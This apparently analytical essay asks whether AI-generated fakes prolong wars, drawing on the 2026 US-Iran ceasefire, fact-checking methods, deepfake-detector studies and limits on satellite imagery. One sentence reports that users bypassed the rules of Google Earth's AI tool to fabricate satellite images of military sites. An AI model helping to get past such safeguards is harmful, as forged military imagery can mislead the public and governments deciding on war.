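Forged evidence of a breach is more likely to restart a war if it comes from someone who opposes a ceasefire that both governments want. Syngman Rhee could try to wreck the Korean armistice by releasing prisoners only because his forces guarded them. A militia, an ally left out of the talks or a small group of officers could now post forged footage of a massacre without needing that kind of control. The two governments would have to check the footage before their publics demanded a response, and they may have little time. It took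 four days to confirm that the Minab video was genuine.

### The ceasefire between the United States and Iran

According to anlen and Alimardani, BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh thought by mid-March that the Iran war might already have broken the record for viral AI-generated content in a conflict. The United States and Iran still announced a ceasefire 38 days after the war began. The table of main events draws on ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) and *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026), and Nakhoul and Irish's *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026).

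| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| 7 April | The United States and Iran announce a two-week ceasefire |
| 11 April | Talks in Pakistan end without an agreement |
| 13 April | The United States begins a blockade of Iranian ports |
| 21 April | Trump extends the ceasefire indefinitely |
| 17 June | The two countries sign a memorandum that starts 60 days of talks |
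| 8 July | The United States strikes Iran for a second night running, and Trump calls the deal "over" |
| 17 November | The war is in stalemate, with an American blockade in force |

The April ceasefire shows that governments can agree to stop shooting even when fakes are widespread. The fakes may still have delayed it, since nobody knows when the war would have paused without them. If they doubled the time it took, the ceasefire would have come on 19 March in their absence. The June 2025 war involved fewer fakes and ended in 12 days, but the two wars differed in many other ways. For example, the attackers in 2026 began by killing Iran's supreme leader.

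A ceasefire also requires much less agreement than a settlement. In April, the two sides did not have to decide who would control the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes, or what would happen to Iran's nuclear programme. Israel took no part in the discussions. The June memorandum reopened the strait, ended the blockade and let Iran sell its oil freely, but it left most nuclear questions to later talks.

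ABC News traces the breakdown in July to Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the strait, followed by heavier American strikes. Its two timelines include no forged video, recording or message. News reports might miss a forgery that only intelligence agencies knew about, but an attack on a cargo ship is hard to invent because the owner, crew and insurer all know whether it happened.

Between April and July, Iran repeatedly hit commercial ships, the United States made limited strikes in return, and Iran then attacked American allies in the Gulf. The ceasefire survived several of these real exchanges, which suggests that one forged attack would not have ended it while both governments wanted it to continue.

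Some of the trouble came from the memorandum's terms. It required Iran only to use its "best efforts" to provide safe passage through the strait, so the parties could dispute whether an attack on a ship broke the agreement. Iran also insisted that the deal covered the fighting in Lebanon between Israel and the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah. Accurate footage of every incident would not have resolved either disagreement.

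By November, according to Nakhoul and Irish, both sides were acting as if time favoured them. Trump was counting on the blockade to force Iran to give way over its nuclear programme, and had concluded that more bombing would not change the outcome. Iran's leaders wanted the United States to make the first move. This looks like mutual optimism about which side could hold out longer, not about who would win a battle. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, explained it differently, saying that neither side had good options and each was asking for terms the other could not accept. A senior European official said Washington was demanding too much of Iran, while meeting Iran's demands would be too politically damaging for Washington.

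If Ross is right, better information would not produce a deal. If the two governments are too optimistic, the information they need concerns Iran's economy and Trump's political position, and much of it is public. Iran's leaders raised their demands after Trump's Republican Party and Netanyahu suffered election setbacks, and those results were real.

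## How belligerents can still check the facts

Leaders can see far more of a war today than Japan's leaders could in October 1944, when officers in Tokyo had no way to observe the American fleet. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones over the front day and night, so a commander can often watch an attack as it happens. Spy satellites photograph the areas behind the front, and listening stations pick up the other side's radio traffic. This is a serious objection to the idea that synthetic media prolongs wars. Ways of checking fakes have multiplied along with the fakes, and the people who decide when to stop fighting have the best ones. Opposing leaders' estimates of how the war is going might converge faster than in earlier wars, whatever the public is watching.

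In the worked example, A and B learned only from who won each battle, and a deal became possible after about seven battles if A was strong and eleven if A was weak. If they also had a count of the losses in each battle, and it was as informative as the result and independent of it, a deal would become possible after about four battles if A was strong and seven if A was weak. Drone video that only confirmed who won would not help, because both sides already knew that.

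### Who can see what

The table lists the main sources of evidence about a modern war. Geolocated footage is video that checkers have matched to maps or satellite images to work out where it was filmed.

| Source | Who can use it | Where a fake could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Live drone video | The army that flies the drone | Clips that units edit and pass on later |
| Spy satellites | A few governments | Almost nowhere, unless the enemy breaks into the system |
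| Radio and phone intercepts | Armies and intelligence agencies | Cloned voices, if the enemy knows who is listening |
| Commercial satellites | Paying customers, within limits that governments request | Copies that circulate online |
| Geolocated footage | Everyone | The footage itself |
| Independent front-line maps | Everyone | Footage that the mapmakers accept |
| Loss counts | Everyone | Photographs of wrecked vehicles |

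Leaders have access to the sources that are hardest to fake. The main exception is intercepted communications, which are easier to fake. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies used real operators to send fake radio traffic, and voice cloning would make the same deception easier.

Some public sources are also hard to corrupt. The Russian news outlet Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service have named more than 100,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine, using obituaries, cemeteries and local news. Mediazona has also estimated total deaths from Russia's register of inheritance cases. A forger would have to invent dead men with families and estates to inflate these counts, or silence thousands of relatives to shrink them. But inheritance cases appear months after a death, and a government can stop publishing its records.

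### Checking a claimed capture

Suppose a Russian channel posts a ten-second clip of a soldier waving a flag on a roof and says the army has taken the village. A checker first looks for earlier copies, because many false claims need no AI. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) notes that a genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story. If the same clip appeared last year, the checker can stop.

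The next step is to find where the camera was by matching roofs, roads and tree lines to satellite images. A match used to be good evidence that soldiers had reached the place, but the AI-altered flag videos also match. ISW found that some channels post maps or reference points with their altered clips to help people confirm the location.

The checker then dates the footage. Shadows give the time of day, and crops, snow and newly damaged buildings narrow down the week if the checker has recent satellite images for comparison. An altered clip can pass this test too if it was made from recent drone video. Next, the checker looks for visible mistakes. Besides the oversized soldiers and melting flags, ISW noticed shadows that did not fit, and cuts that joined a close-up of a soldier to a wide view of a village as if they were one scene.

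The last step, comparing the clip with other evidence, now matters most. An army that holds a village usually leaves other traces. Its drones fly from nearby, its supply vehicles use the roads, and the enemy shells it. If Russian aircraft bomb the village two days after the announcement, or Ukraine films its own soldiers there, Russia's claim to hold it is probably false. Comparing evidence takes time, and the fake circulates in the meantime.

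Even a perfect check may not establish who controls a place. In much of Ukraine, small groups of soldiers from both sides hide in the same ruins. Russian soldiers did get into Dobropillya but could not stay. Two honest mapmakers with the same videos could draw the front line in different places, and governments negotiating over that line have far stronger reasons to disagree.

### How far software can help

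Detection software looks for traces that video generators leave in a file. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, including wartime footage. About 70% of the videos were made or altered with AI. The researchers compressed each video up to 20 times to imitate reposting on platforms such as WhatsApp and TikTok. With each detector set to wrongly flag only 1% of the real videos, the best one caught 14% of the fakes.

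An alarm from that detector is strong evidence that a clip is fake, with a likelihood ratio of about 14. Someone who thought a clip equally likely to be real or fake would put the chance that it is fake at 93% after an alarm. The absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that the clip is real, since it lowers the chance of a fake only to 46%. Another detector caught 74% of the fakes at its normal setting but also flagged 44% of the real videos, a ratio of about 1.7. In the experiment with 973 Americans, ordinary viewers did as well by eye as this second detector.

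Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, made their fakes much as the makers of the flag videos do. They gave nine video generators the first frames of real footage of wars, disasters and other crises, and produced 16,056 clips. Seven older detectors that had mostly done well on public tests did about as well as chance on these clips. A newer group of detectors caught 46% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after the fakes were altered to imitate the effects of sharing on social media.

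People also struggled with the clips from Seedance 2.0, recognising only 41% of them. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026, so the makers of the Russian flag videos will probably rely more on Seedance and its successors.

Both research teams designed their tests to be hard, and checkers sometimes have better material than the tests used. A general can ask a unit for its original file, which still has the traces that reposting destroys. The original helps only partly, because Liu and colleagues found that one leading detector did much worse on their videos even before any compression.

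Results for still images are better. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that correctly classified 86% of a set of highly realistic images, more than 20 percentage points better than ten earlier methods. A social media company runs it on millions of posts a day and uses the results to find accounts that post too much AI-made content.

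It is easier to tell whether an account posts fakes than whether a single clip is fake. Suppose an account posts 50 videos, and a detector catches 14% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos. The detector will flag about seven if all 50 are fake, but probably one or none if they are all real. The same method could expose a military unit that regularly submits fakes. It works only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated from one clip to the next, because a forger who found a way past the detector would get all 50 fakes through.

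Another approach is to prove that real footage is real. C2PA, the main technical standard for this, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Mahsa Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that this was not yet a factor in the Iran war, because most phones don't sign pictures, most AI models don't label what they make, and most platforms don't show the records. Social media sites can also strip the record from a file, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026).

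As long as so few real videos are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a video is fake. A valid signature can confirm that a camera recorded a soldier raising a flag at noon on Tuesday, but not that his army held the village that evening. Signed records would therefore expose the AI-altered flag videos but not the staged ones. They may also help the enemy identify whoever filmed.

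### AI for the checkers

AI helps with the slower parts of fact-checking. It can transcribe and translate hours of intercepted radio conversation, search for earlier copies of a picture, and pick out damaged buildings in thousands of satellite images. Much of this can be done without a chatbot. According to *Blind Spots*, a 2026 article in the Columbia Journalism Review, the investigative group Bellingcat used a tool that maps damage across Iran and the Gulf from satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud.

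*WildAIGC-Bench*, for example, divides the work between software and people. Automated tasks search news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for suspicious images and prepare notes on each one. Human reviewers then decide whether the evidence concerns that image. The resulting collection contains 600 AI-made or edited pictures that had circulated as evidence, and 638 genuine photographs.

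This help makes checking easier, but it still requires someone who knows the subject. Grok dismissed real pictures of the Minab school, and DW, which runs its own fact-checking team, admitted in March 2026 that AI-made images from Iran had fooled it too. Investigators now also have to show that a camera took a picture, as well as where and when it was taken.

### Fake satellite images and missing real ones

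Checkers usually rely on satellite images to expose other fakes, so fake satellite images are a particular problem. Russia published some in 2014 to blame Ukraine for shooting down a Malaysian airliner, but now anyone can take a real picture from Google Earth and ask an AI tool to add craters and smoke. ISW reports that users have already bypassed the rules of Google Earth's own AI tool to make false pictures of military sites. Most viewers don't know what a fire looks like from orbit, so they are unlikely to notice a mistake.

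In March 2026 the Tehran Times, an Iranian state-linked newspaper, posted before-and-after pictures of an American radar in Qatar that it said Iran had destroyed. The post got over 950,000 views. DW matched the first picture to a Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain from February 2025, with every vehicle in the same place. In the second picture, buildings had changed shape. Iran had in fact hit the Bahrain base, and real satellite images showed the damage. People who believed the fake were right that Iran could hit American bases but wrong about what it had destroyed.

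The company that owns the satellite can often settle such a case. When pictures appeared to show the passenger terminal at Niger's main airport on fire, the American firm Vantor used its own images to show that they were fake, according to an AFP report in Dawn. But the company must be willing to release its pictures, and American companies released far fewer during the Iran war.

Planet Labs, which photographs most of the world's land every day, began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days on 6 March and extended the delay to fourteen days on 11 March. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet said on 4 April that it would withhold images of the conflict indefinitely at the US government's request. Vantor also restricted access, but said it was following its own policy. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that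 the limits spread to Gaza and southern Lebanon, and that Planet had restored some access by November.

The European Union also delayed free images from its Sentinel satellites by 24 hours. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that one delay, over the eastern Mediterranean and Gaza, began in March without announcement. Another, over the Gulf of Oman, followed an American request in July.

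American officials feared that Iran would use commercial images to target their troops. CJR reported in May that there was no evidence Iran had used images from American companies, and that Iran had its own sources, including a Chinese-built satellite. Sam Lair, a weapons researcher, agreed that adversaries should not get fresh images but thought a two-week delay was enough to prevent that. He suspected the indefinite limit had more to do with embarrassment. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other suppliers soon offered images of the same places.

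*The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how Washington Post reporters assessed damage to American bases using 128 satellite images that Iranian state-linked media had published. They checked 109 of the images against Sentinel images, which are too coarse to show a soldier or a flag but can show that a large building has burned. They found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the American government had acknowledged. They also used older Planet images to find ten damaged structures that Iran's pictures had not included, so the Iranian set was accurate but incomplete.

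The limits on imagery probably had little effect on what either government knew, because Iran had its own pictures and the American military knew which of its buildings had burned. The limits had more effect on the public and on mediators without satellites. Benjamin Strick, an investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first one to three days after a strike. Forged evidence of a ceasefire breach could also do the most harm in those days, and a fourteen-day delay would keep outside experts from disproving it until long after one side had retaliated.

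According to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), the restrictions also hinder outside monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme. The programme is one of the main issues the United States and Iran have failed to agree on, and any deal about it would need evidence that both sides accept.

### Does openness make peace easier?

In the simplest bargaining models, full openness prevents war. In the example based on Slantchev and Tarar's model, B did not know whether A was strong or weak, and risked war by offering A a share of 0.3. If B could see A's strength, it would offer 0.6 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak A, and either would accept its offer.

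Partial openness is less reliable. In the same example, an accurate but incomplete report can make B doubt A's strength just enough to risk the low offer, even if A is strong. The lost skirmish in Fey's work did similar harm, and Sorokin and Winter found that informing only one side can also do such harm.

Slantchev expected weak states to resist being observed. In the example, if B is fairly sure that A is strong, a weak A gets 0.6 while its weakness is hidden and 0.3 once B learns of it. Governments at war try to hide their own side while watching the other. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies to limit images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would use them. The following year the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images bought by the American government. A belligerent that relies on an ally for information about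 the battlefield can lose it when the ally changes its policy.

Accurate news can harden demands too. If public images show that an army is weaker than its enemy thought, the enemy will ask for more. The weaker side might lower its demands by as much, but if it already knew about its weakness, only the enemy's estimate changes. If the enemy had been too pessimistic about its own chances, the room for a deal then shrinks but does not disappear.

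For example, suppose A knows that its chance of winning is 0.4, B thinks A's chance is 0.5, and fighting on costs each side 0.1 of what is at stake. A will accept as little as 0.3, and B will give up to 0.6. Once B learns the truth, it will give at most 0.5. A deal is still possible, but the best terms A can get are worse, and its leader may be unable to sign them if the public expects more.

Openness can also make secret deals harder. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey if the Soviet Union took its own out of Cuba, and his officials denied any trade. The missiles in Turkey were gone by the following April. Today analysts with commercial satellite images would probably notice the empty launch sites, and Kennedy's opponents would ask what he had received in return.

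Monitoring has helped more clearly when both sides already wanted an agreement. After Egypt and Israel agreed in 1975 to separate their forces in the Sinai, American civilians staffed a warning post near the main passes, and the United States photographed the area from the air and shared the results with both governments. The two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. Because both had chosen the arrangement, the case is better evidence that shared information can protect a deal than that it can produce one.

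### When the facts do not reach the leader, or do not move him

A president relies on summaries from his staff, and the more video, intercepts and maps an army collects, the more its officers can choose from to support an optimistic report. The Russian army had thousands of drones when its officers brought false maps to Abu Dhabi. Better sensors help a leader only if someone is willing to show him bad news or he asks for evidence that his commanders have not selected.

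Outsiders have even less control over who listens. Emily Tripp, director of Airwars, told CJR that investigators now need costly satellite images for their accounts to be "believed by those with the power to act".

Leaders can also accept the facts and go on fighting. In November 1951, staff officers from both sides in Korea worked out together where the front line ran and marked it on a map, but the war lasted another twenty months.
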